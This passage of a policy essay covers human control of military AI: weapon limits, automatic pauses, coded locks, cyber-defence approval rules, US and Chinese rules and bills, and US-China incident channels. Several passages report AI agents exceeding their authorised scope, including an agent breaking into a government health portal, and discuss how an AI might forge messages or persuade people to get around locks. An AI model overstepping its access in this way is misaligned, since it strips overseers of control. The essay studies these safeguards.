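Once a weapon loses contact with its operator, these limits are the only control left. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. It carried cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna to reach an operator, so any human judgement had to come before launch. The article also warns that weapons that keep learning after deployment may behave in ways that testing did not cover. A state could reduce that danger by freezing the software during a mission and retesting it after every update.

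Commanders can also make waiting safer by approving defensive actions in advance while leaving any decision to attack to people. If automatic interceptors stop enough missiles to prevent 60% of the loss, L again falls from 20 to 8. Automating the defence can therefore protect human control over the decision to attack.

This works only if "defensive" is defined narrowly, since some planners would also call a strike on the launchers defensive. One workable rule is that the machine may hit only things already flying towards the base. Interceptors that cover a whole country can still worry a rival, because a state that can shoot down a weakened retaliation has less to fear from striking first.

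### Automatic pauses

Stock exchanges offer a tested model for stopping machines that react to each other. After the 2010 flash crash, American regulators approved price bands for individual shares. For most of the day, shares in most large companies must trade within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 index normally stops the whole market for 15 minutes, which happened four times in March 2020. Traders can use the pause to find out whether real news or a malfunctioning program moved prices.

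A military pause would also need a trigger, a waiting period and a person who can restart the system. The trigger might be two automatic rises in alert level within a minute. In the earlier alert spiral, where each reply was 10% larger than the last, the twentieth reply was nearly seven times the first rise. If one side's software pauses after two replies and the rival's software only reacts, the exchange ends at less than one and a half times the first rise. The rival doesn't have to agree to the pause or even know about it. The pause prevents further action without approval and gives people time to investigate, which can make their judgement more valuable.

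Pauses can backfire. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early twice within four days, and regulators suspended the rule. Many observers thought investors sold faster as prices neared the trigger because they feared being unable to sell later. Commanders who see their own system approaching a pause might also hurry to act. A rival might also set off the pause with decoys and attack while it lasts, so the pause should stop alerts and attacks but leave the interceptors running.

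### Locks and two-person rules

A coded lock prevents action without approval even if the software does not follow its orders. The United States began fitting such locks, called permissive action links, to nuclear weapons in Europe in the 1960s. The weapon can't detonate without the correct code, and later versions of the lock shut down after several wrong attempts. American rules also forbid anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. In the control centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers must act together at switches too far apart for one person to reach both.

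The state needs to keep the code off every network the AI system can enter. An AI agent that goes beyond its orders can't use a code it doesn't have. It may still forge a message or persuade someone to help, so the people who hold the code need to receive their orders by a route the AI doesn't control.

A two-person rule is valuable mainly because it stops a single rogue officer or intruder. It may do little to improve judgement about whether an alarm is real. Suppose each officer approves 95% of real alarms and 10% of false ones, and they judge independently. By the earlier formula, one officer's review is worth about 4.03. If both must agree, they approve about 90% of real alarms and 1% of false ones, and the review is worth about 4.02.

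### Independent warning and practice at refusing

Separate warning sources make human judgement more valuable, as the second radar did at the air base, but only if they fail for different reasons. Two radars that use the same AI program to classify targets may mistake the same decoys for missiles. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump tells agencies to bring in AI models from several suppliers. The policy is meant to speed up adoption and reduce dependence on one company, but a command could also use one supplier's model to check another's.

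Practice can also raise the value of judgement, because people often miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to find objects in images. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. An officer watching a machine that is right 99% of the time has a similar problem. Airports deal with it by inserting pictures of weapons into luggage scans, and armed forces could insert false alarms into exercises.

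Officers also need a reason to refuse. With the air-base payoffs, they should strike only if they are more than 91% sure that the attack is real. An officer who is 49% sure and refuses to strike should therefore get a good mark, even if the attack in the exercise turns out to be real. Organisers need to keep these exercises off the live warning system, where training data caused the false alarm of 1979.

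The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June 2026, would require regular tests of whether operators can still identify targets and assess threats by hand. It would also let operators report doubts about a weapon without fear of reprisal. A companion bill would make the Pentagon assess how AI affects soldiers' skills, according to *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military*, published by Kelly's office.

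Procedures can also discourage refusal. In September 2026 Hegseth ordered faster approval of weapons against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, and that commanders must weigh the risk of delay. The memo, which the Pentagon later reissued (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), covers getting equipment to troops and doesn't change the rules for using it. If commanders used the same procedure for strikes, a tired officer would find it easier to approve than to refuse.

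### A cyber-defence system that can't hit back alone

Suppose software protects the air base's supply network. It may block traffic and disconnect infected computers immediately, but it must get a person's approval before acting on a foreign network.

Suppose malware infects one computer at two in the morning, and the number of infected machines doubles every ten seconds. After one minute there are 64, and after two minutes there are 4,096. Software that isolates computers within five seconds may limit the loss to one or two, while an officer who takes two minutes may lose the network. If the software isolated computers by mistake, staff can reconnect them in the morning.

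The software then traces the malware to a server abroad and finds a way to erase it. Suppose it is 90% sure that the server belongs to the attackers. Erasing the right server is worth +2, because the attack ends sooner. But if the server is a hospital's hijacked computer or part of the rival's nuclear warning network, erasing it is worth −50. The expected value of erasing it at once is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 50, or −3.2. If the software waits and a perfect reviewer decides in time, the expected value is 0.9 × 2, or 1.8.

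The attackers may move to another server before the review ends. The state then gets zero from the counterattack, which is still better than −3.2. Erasing the server immediately would beat doing nothing only if the software were more than about 96% sure.

If the state requires approval, some attackers will copy stolen files elsewhere before it can stop them. The state also has to keep blocking the malware while people investigate. Isolation disrupts supply, because the base can't order fuel or spare parts through disconnected computers. A person should also approve the isolation of a few critical systems. If the software cut off an early-warning radar, the country's leaders might think the enemy had done it.

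Attackers often work through other people's devices, so the rule should let the software change only machines that its own command administers. Changing any other machine, including a private router in Ohio, would need approval. AI agents exceeded their authorised scope in 2026, so the software should have no passwords or tools for entering other networks. A separate gateway could block its attempts to log in to them.

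Pentagon guidance in force since September 2026 treats AI-written code as unverified and requires a human to approve AI-made changes to functions critical to security or safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

### American rules and bills

Directive 3000.09 would not require this cyber safeguard, because it excludes cyber capabilities. For the weapons it covers, it calls for designs that allow appropriate human judgement, but it doesn't require a human in the loop. A weapon must finish its engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more instructions.

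Senior Pentagon officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them. Human-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against missile attacks are generally exempt. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need, but a law passed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

The directive dates from 2012, and the Pentagon last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive (Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026)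 argues for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them.

Trump's memorandum also cancelled the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI and its guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from removing humans from actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decisions about using nuclear weapons. The new memorandum calls for a classified annex, which may contain a replacement.

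The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 still sets out a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. This is useful against an automatic launch system, but it is a statement of policy with no penalty attached. It also gives much less protection against a misleading AI assessment that reaches the president before the decision.

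Military doctrine is moving towards more delegation to AI. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its guidance on choosing targets to envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The guidance also says future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that humans are always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. The Phalanx gun can select and strike targets by itself, so whether the official's second claim is true depends on whether the Phalanx counts as AI.

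In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would turn much of this policy into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would require that operators be able to intervene or stop a system and that the Pentagon record failures and near misses. AI could not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it could still help choose nuclear targets. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the draft also bans lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", so the reach of the ban depends largely on how "appropriate" is interpreted.

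The committee largely followed a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Before they introduced it, Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) reported that it would require human oversight and a manual override only "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". Reliability alone is a poor reason to remove an override, since even a rare false alarm could start a war.

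Kelly's bill has more detailed safeguards. Before a weapon could enter service to operate without human supervision, independent testers would have to try to jam and deceive it, and the Pentagon would have to retest it after major software changes. Staff would have to report any case where a system chose the wrong target, even if it never fired. But several design duties apply only "when appropriate given system design", and the U.S. Senate text defines force as kinetic, so the bill wouldn't cover the attack on the foreign server. A bipartisan House bill from July would leave the final decision on lethal force to humans, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

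None of these bills had become law by mid-November. The House had passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate had not taken up its committee's version, and staff were negotiating a compromise, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The bills expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress doesn't finish them. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee after that, which may give the human-judgement rules another chance.

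Rules also need people to apply them. In October, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten Pentagon AI projects. Officials on four said their requirements didn't match the department's principles for responsible AI, and officials on three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches these principles had filled three of its ten posts as of February, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

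### The nearest Chinese rules

China has no known public military rule as detailed as Directive 3000.09. Its strongest rule against an unauthorised launch is probably that the Central Military Commission, chaired by the Party leader, controls nuclear use. Chinese civilian guidance is closer to the American language on AI. In 2021, a committee under the science ministry issued ethical norms stating that people should be able to suspend an AI system at any time. A national AI safety framework added a principle of preventing loss of control in 2025. Neither document sets up a weapons review, and China's Cybersecurity Law leaves military networks to separate rules made by the Central Military Commission.

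China once stored its nuclear warheads apart from its missiles. This was a strong physical safeguard because software could not launch a warhead before soldiers had fetched it. If China now keeps warheads on some of its silo-based missiles so that it can launch them quickly, those missiles no longer have that safeguard, and China depends more on locks and procedures that outsiders know very little about.

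### Whether a rival can exploit restraint

Even supporters of tighter rules worry about falling behind. In a summary of their bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026), Coons and Reed warn that failing to match China and Russia risks "ceding decisive military advantage". If only one state makes its machines wait, its rival may attack during the delay.

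In the starting air-base case, a rival that is certain the home side will wait does better by waiting too, getting 7.5 instead of the 4.5 it would get by acting at once. In the prisoner's dilemma version, L is 60 and a rival that acts at once does another 10 of damage. The rival then gets 3.5 by waiting and 4.5 by acting at once. If it acts, the home side gets 9.5 − 0.6 × 60 − 10, or −36.5. Since a state can't be sure which game it is in, it should prefer protections that work in either.

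| Design | Effect | How a rival might exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersal and shelters | Lower the cost of waiting | Buy more missiles |
| Distance between units | Lowers the cost of waiting | Move into the empty space |
| Limits on area, time, targets and force | Prevent unapproved action outside the limits | Attack from just outside them |
| Advance approval for interceptors only | Lowers the cost of waiting | Use decoys to drain the interceptors |
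| Automatic pauses | Prevent further unapproved action | Trigger a pause and attack during it |
| Locks and two-person rules | Prevent action without approval | Kill the people with the codes or cut their communications |
| Separate warning sources | Raise the value of judgement | Deceive several sensors at once |
| Drills that reward refusal | Raise the value of judgement | Hope that officers doubt a real attack |
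| Approval before foreign cyber action | Prevents action without approval | Move servers before the review ends |

The objection mostly does not apply to dispersal, separate sensors, good drills, or automatic interceptors that defend only the base, because these make a state stronger even if its rival has automated everything. A rival can try to overcome these measures, but it gains nothing from their adoption. Locks, pauses and distance are riskier because they can delay a response that the state needs.

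It therefore makes sense for the state to protect its forces before restricting its strike system. Once dispersal has cut L to 8, waiting is already the better choice against any rival in the example, so a lock that makes the system wait for a person gives up nothing. This advantage may not last, because a rival that bought two and a half times as many missiles could threaten the same damage as before. The state would then have to disperse its forces further or build more shelters.

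## What rivals have agreed and whether crisis channels work

Dispersal and shelters make it safer for a state to wait, but they don't change what its rival's machines will do. An agreement might change that. If Washington and Beijing both promised to keep people in charge of attacks, and could explain an accident to each other quickly, each would have less reason to fear the other's systems or to speed up its own.

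Supporters of US-China talks on military AI don't expect the two countries to trust each other much. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) argues that military AI may be the easiest AI issue for them to discuss because both want to avoid an unintended war. They could agree in advance how to handle an AI cyberattack on the wrong target, or a collision between two drone ships, without giving up any weapons. RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026) compares such talks with SALT, the negotiations that limited American and Soviet missiles in the 1970s. Those governments didn't trust each other either, but both thought an imperfect agreement was safer than none.

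The starting case of the air-base example supports this view, because neither state would gain by breaking an agreement to wait if it expected the other to keep it.

Critics argue that an agreement would restrain the United States more than China. CNAS concedes that China has a poor record of keeping promises, including a 2015 deal on cybersecurity. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose arms control for AI altogether. But the United States and China haven't agreed to any AI arms control. Their recent arrangements are closer to confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make a rival's conduct easier to read (War on the Rocks, 2026). The arrangements don't limit what either country may develop, and they include no means of enforcement.

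### From Lima to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In Lima that November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also said both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, according to the Chinese state television report *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”* (CCTV News, 2026).

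The Lima statement is a political commitment that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It doesn't mention the warnings and advice that lead to that decision, although the American, British and French promise of 2022 did. Shanahan cites the Lima statement as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or executing a launch, but the text doesn't mention execution. A leader who switched on an automatic retaliation system during a crisis could even claim that switching it on was the human decision.

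The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of president in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to the staffing of the delegations, which came from diplomatic and security offices that had neither technical expertise in the most advanced AI models nor authority over them.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese government announced, as a formal result of the summit, that they had agreed to launch a new government dialogue. The US government had published no matching statement when Asia Society analysed the plan that summer.

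The two governments' accounts were closer after Xi visited Washington on 24 September. The American account said they would set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Super intelligence is the Trump administration's name for AI. *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), the account by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported that Xi wanted to continue the dialogue, prevent misuse of AI and keep the technology under human control. It didn't say that Trump had agreed on human control, and it left out the incident channel, though CCTV News later confirmed that both sides had accepted one.

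Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have 'responsibility to ensure AI development'*. That position is hard to reconcile with a joint commitment to new limits, but a channel for reporting accidents wouldn't require new limits.

It isn't clear whether the channel works yet. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV News in the autumn that he understood it was already running. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still didn't specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Two days later, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the governments hadn't yet settled the details. All three could be right if officials have opened a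 line but haven't agreed when to use it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Washington's lead official on relations with China, described a new understanding about military AI in a television interview. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes three versions of it. He said the leaders had agreed on human involvement in every military decision an AI system makes. He also said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

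These versions are different promises. The first covers every military decision an AI system makes, and if it counts the Phalanx gun as AI, sailors could no longer leave the gun to fire by itself. The second allows the gun to fire by itself but forbids autonomy in major actions. The third requires a person to be involved when a major operation begins, but software could apparently choose the targets afterwards. Bessent didn't define "major" or "involved", and an officer who approves everything a machine recommends is involved in some sense. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

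For now, the understanding rests on one American official's account of a conversation, and VOA reports that it doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. China has confirmed at most part of it. Xinhua said Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (translation from Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026), but the quoted words don't mention military operations. Beijing probably has no objection to Bessent's general point, since a Chinese defence spokesman said in March that people must control all relevant weapon systems, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). But that was China's own position, stated eight months before the meeting. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that by late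 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

It is also unclear whether officials held the round of talks due by November. On 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents discussed AI, but that may not have counted as the promised round. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

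In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also joined Vladimir Putin in declaring that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised to talk about reducing nuclear risks but set no date, and Putin said the declaration wouldn't force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

### Sisson's and Jiang's proposals

Two members of the unofficial Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had proposed more precise rules shortly before the September summit. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes their proposals. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications, or on its strategically important infrastructure. She argues that an autonomous system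 could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the country it attacked might be unable to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack.

Sisson's rule is attractive because neither side would have to give up a capability, but it would need to define "start" carefully. An officer could approve a cyber operation against a Chinese supply depot, and the software could then move from the depot's network into an early-warning system that shares some of the depot's computers. A person would have started the operation, but nobody would have decided to enter the early-warning system. To prevent this, the rule would have to require a new approval whenever software moves into another protected network.

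Spying is harder to deal with. Software that enters a nuclear command network to copy files may look exactly like software that is preparing to disable the network, and both governments will want to keep collecting intelligence. Requiring human approval for any entry, whatever its purpose, would at least stop software from deciding to enter on its own. But the two sides would need to know which networks the rule protects, and giving a rival a complete list would help it find targets.

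Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed red lines that would stop AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, along with protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise the two governments could use the same phrase to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. Jiang acknowledges in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that defining the phrase in practice will take more research on how armed forces use AI. In October 2025 the experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue still had no agreed glossary, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025). A short list of actions that always need a person's approval might be easier to negotiate than a general definition.

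Jiang's last proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. He worries that one country's defensive software could respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other could mistake this for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened.

Neither government has publicly endorsed these plans, and it is difficult to show which danger to address first. Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, quotes Sisson's admission that no accepted method exists for estimating how likely any kind of AI-powered crisis is. Xiao, who belongs to the Chinese side of the dialogue, sees the deeper problem as a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself make the other less secure. She wants both governments to state their red lines without constantly expanding them, and to keep official channels open even in a crisis.

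### What the Cold War channels did

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 convinced Washington and Moscow that they needed a faster way to communicate. They signed a hotline agreement in June 1963, and the line opened that August. It carried encrypted written messages rather than voice calls, although it was nicknamed the "red telephone."

In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the area only to investigate. He was explaining something Soviet forces might soon see for themselves, and he asked almost nothing of them. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the same line to threaten military action if Israel didn't stop its advance into Syria, and Johnson sent the American fleet closer.

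The United States used the line again during the 1973 war. In 1987 the two countries agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanent offices that exchange notifications, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. On 31 October 2016 Barack Obama used the channel to warn Putin about interference in the American election, War on the Rocks reports. By then WikiLeaks had been publishing stolen Democratic Party emails for months, so even an instant warning would have come too late to prevent much of the damage.

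The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a problem closer to the air-base case. American and Soviet ships followed each other closely, and a captain who saw guns turning towards his ship might have had only moments to respond. The agreement required crews to keep their distance, signal their intentions and avoid simulated attacks on each other's ships. Officers from the two navies also met every year to review incidents. Because the crews knew the rules, they could often interpret each other's behaviour without waiting for a message from the capital.

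Dangerous encounters continued after the agreement. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, where the two governments disagreed about rights of passage. But the agreement survived, and the navies had a routine way to argue about such cases. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre have proposed a similar agreement for autonomous vehicles. It could, for example, forbid drone boats from practising attack runs on the other side's ships, or require a signal when no person is steering.

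These measures all depended on both sides wanting to avoid an accidental war, and a government that no longer sees a benefit can easily drop them. In 2023, during its war in Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing military information under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on transparency between armed forces.

### The calls China didn't answer

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. The United States said the balloon was for spying, and China said it was a civilian airship that had blown off course. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak with his Chinese counterpart that day, and China refused.

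Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, questions the value of the existing military hotline because Chinese officials didn't take American calls during the incident. According to The Straits Times, she attributes this to the Chinese system, in which junior officers can't take the initiative with Americans and nobody wants to talk until the top leaders have agreed on a response, "which may take days if not longer".

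China's defence ministry gave another reason at the time, saying the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Chinese officials have also worried that dependable crisis channels would make American forces feel safer operating near China's coast. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the problem is slow approval, Beijing could authorise duty officers to accept a message and send a short reply while the leaders deliberate. If China's leaders chose silence as a protest or to keep the Americans cautious, they would order those officers not to answer.

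The balloon was already down when Austin called, so China's refusal to take the call didn't put its forces in immediate danger. Its leaders might answer if missiles appeared to be in flight. In September 2026 Xi asked for regular communication between the two armed forces to prevent crises, according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI*. But if a government takes days to approve a conversation in a slow crisis, it can't count on arranging one within minutes when it needs to.

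### What an incident message has to do

Suppose American software defending a military network follows an intruder through several computers and ends up inside a Chinese early-warning system. Chinese operators notice the intrusion and have to judge whether an attack has begun.

An American message can help only if the Chinese operators can match it to what they see. It should say which system the software entered, when it entered and which addresses it is using. Jiang suggests a government could describe an operation as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. At first, "under investigation" would usually be the only honest choice. The message should also say what the Americans have done to stop the software and when they will write again. If it includes the software's addresses and passwords, the operators can block the software themselves and check that the traffic has stopped.

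Those details are much more persuasive than an apology. In the earlier example, a side that had suffered a strike was 33% sure that its rival's systems waited for people, and an apology raised this to 36%. Suppose that in 60% of cases, a government whose systems normally wait would disclose how the software got in. A government that had automated its attacks would do so in only 10% of cases, because it would lose access it might want to use again. A message with these details then raises the estimate from 33% to 75%, above the 70% at which waiting becomes the better choice. A careful attacker might still reveal one way in and keep a second one secret.

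Once such a channel exists, silence is also evidence. With the same numbers, a side that expects a detailed message and doesn't get one should lower its estimate from 33% to about 18%. A government that opens a channel and then spends hours arguing over the text of a message could therefore look guiltier than one that never opened a channel.

How soon the message arrives depends mostly on who must approve it. Suppose operators need three minutes to detect that their software has strayed, a duty officer needs one minute to approve a standard message, translation and sending take two minutes, and the message takes another four to reach the right commander. It arrives after ten minutes. If senior leaders must approve it instead and need four hours, it arrives after four hours and nine minutes.

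The officers at the air base have only four minutes, so a message that takes ten would reach them too late. In Blair's timeline, an American president has just begun to deliberate ten minutes after a missile launch, so a message could still affect the decision. For the stray software, even a four-hour delay might be acceptable if nobody retaliates in the meantime, because investigators often need days to trace an intrusion. With only four minutes, officers can use only what the two sides told each other beforehand, such as the date of an exercise. That information also has to reach the people watching the screens. Norway gave notice of its 1995 rocket launch, but the notice never reached them.

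Letting duty officers send the first notice makes sense because a mistaken notice may embarrass a government but won't start a war. The notice could say only that a system is behaving unexpectedly and that an investigation has begun, without admitting fault. Sisson told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both countries' leaders, who could then decide what to say next.

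The channel agreed in September may not be set up for a military crisis. According to Mint, it grew out of contacts between US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also lead trade talks. Treasury officials and trade delegations cannot normally reach an air-defence commander within minutes. Asia Society says that in both governments, the people who know most about testing AI models usually have little authority, and those with authority lack the expertise.

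Governments also have to learn about incidents before they can report them. Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for health data, and the company did not publicly apologise until 28 September, by which time a crisis between armed forces would be long over.

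The two sides must then agree on which incidents to report. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. That threshold would leave out software that enters an early-warning network and breaks nothing, though such an intrusion could be more likely to start a war. The threshold should depend on both which system the software entered and how much damage it did.

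### Agreements among many countries

China and the United States have been cautious about wider agreements. Both declined to join the declaration at a February 2026 summit on military AI in Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The head of the Chinese delegation still told the summit that weapon systems must always remain under human control, and urged countries to stop pursuing absolute military advantage. In December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, and the United States and Russia were among those that voted against it.

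The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have not yet produced binding rules. CNAS reports that 54 other countries support the American Political Declaration on military AI. Like the Lima statement, the declaration is only a political commitment.

A Chinese officer can't learn from these texts what American software will do during an alert, but they may supply language that the two rivals could adopt between themselves. According to Fudan University, Jiang wants agreement within the United Nations on red lines for military AI as soon as possible, along with direct communication between the major powers.

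### When a promise can change a rival's decision

A promise to keep humans in charge is easy to make, so a rival has to consider whether a government that planned to break it would make it too. In the starting air-base case, a state that acts at once gets 4.5 whatever the other side does. A state planning to act at once therefore gains nothing by persuading its rival to wait and has no reason to lie, which makes a promise to wait fairly believable.

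A promise of restraint is less credible if an attack also lowers the other side's payoff by 10. A state that plans to act immediately then gets 4.5 if its rival waits and −5.5 if its rival acts too. It wants the rival to wait, so it will promise restraint whether or not it intends to keep the promise. This is still an assurance game, but the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that talk can fail to build trust in such games for this reason.

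Even then, a precise promise can make later behaviour easier to interpret. Suppose both governments have agreed that no software may enter an early-warning network without a person's approval. Chinese officials who find American software in their network know that it is either an accident or a broken promise, and they can demand an explanation at once. Under the Shenzhen understanding, the two sides might first argue about whether the intrusion was "major". War on the Rocks notes that departures from agreed behaviour can give early warning of hostile plans. An American or Chinese officer who objects to automating a step can also cite the president's promise.

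In the prisoner's dilemma version, a state that believes its rival's promise to wait still does better by acting, but its payoff is only 1 higher. If a government would lose more than that by breaking a public promise, perhaps in trade or allies, it would prefer to wait as long as it was sure its rival would wait, and the two states would be in an assurance game. It still wouldn't wait if it expected its rival to act at once, because waiting would then leave it with −36.5 instead of −5.5, and few penalties could outweigh that difference.

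Li Yan (李豔), who directs a technology and security institute in Beijing and supports the new dialogue, describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma in *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*. Li writes that the competitors speed up as calls to slow down grow louder, because neither will pause alone, and proposes incident notices and red lines to keep the race under control. Notices wouldn't stop the race if it is a true prisoner's dilemma, but they could help if each side is racing only because it doubts the other.

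## Whether a rival can verify that humans decide

If two states hurry only because each doubts the other, evidence of human control might reassure them when promises can't. Each would have to show the other that its systems wait for a person's approval and that the person can refuse. Fujimoto and Benz write that no current method can verify whether an advanced AI model will make military decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Checking whether a person approved a decision should be easier, but most proposed methods give firm evidence only after an attack.

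### Why an approval is harder to check than a missile

The 1987 INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz recount that inspectors told the two missiles apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, so they didn't have to rely on anything Soviet officials said.

Inspecting a weapon's hardware can't show whether a human must approve its attacks. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, points out that the same weapon could attack on remote command or by itself, depending only on its control software. Inspectors who read that software can't know what a later update will change. They would also see how the weapon recognises targets, and so which decoys might fool it. Few governments would reveal that to a rival. *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems*, published by JAPCC, a NATO-accredited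 research centre, says that arms control still lacks reliable instruments for the software in weapons.

### Sealed records

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, gave up on proving that a weapon has no autonomous mode, which they considered virtually impossible. They proposed to prove, for each attack, that a person had ordered it. Their scheme, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, would work like this:

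1. The operator's console records what she sees, her hands on the controls, her commands, and codes that identify her and her commander.
2. The state keeps the record. A "glass box", whose design is public, calculates a hash from it and stores the hash with the time of the command. A hash is a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters even one bit of the record.
3. A second glass box on the weapon stores the same code and notes when the weapon fires.
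4. Inspectors from an international body regularly collect the codes and check the boxes.
5. If a weapon seems to have attacked by itself, the body asks the state for the record and compares it with the code.

A record that matched its code would show that a command from a registered console came before the shot and that nobody had rewritten the record since. The codes alone reveal nothing about the operation. Opening a record would reveal what the sensors detected and how the operators work, but the state could limit what it disclosed.

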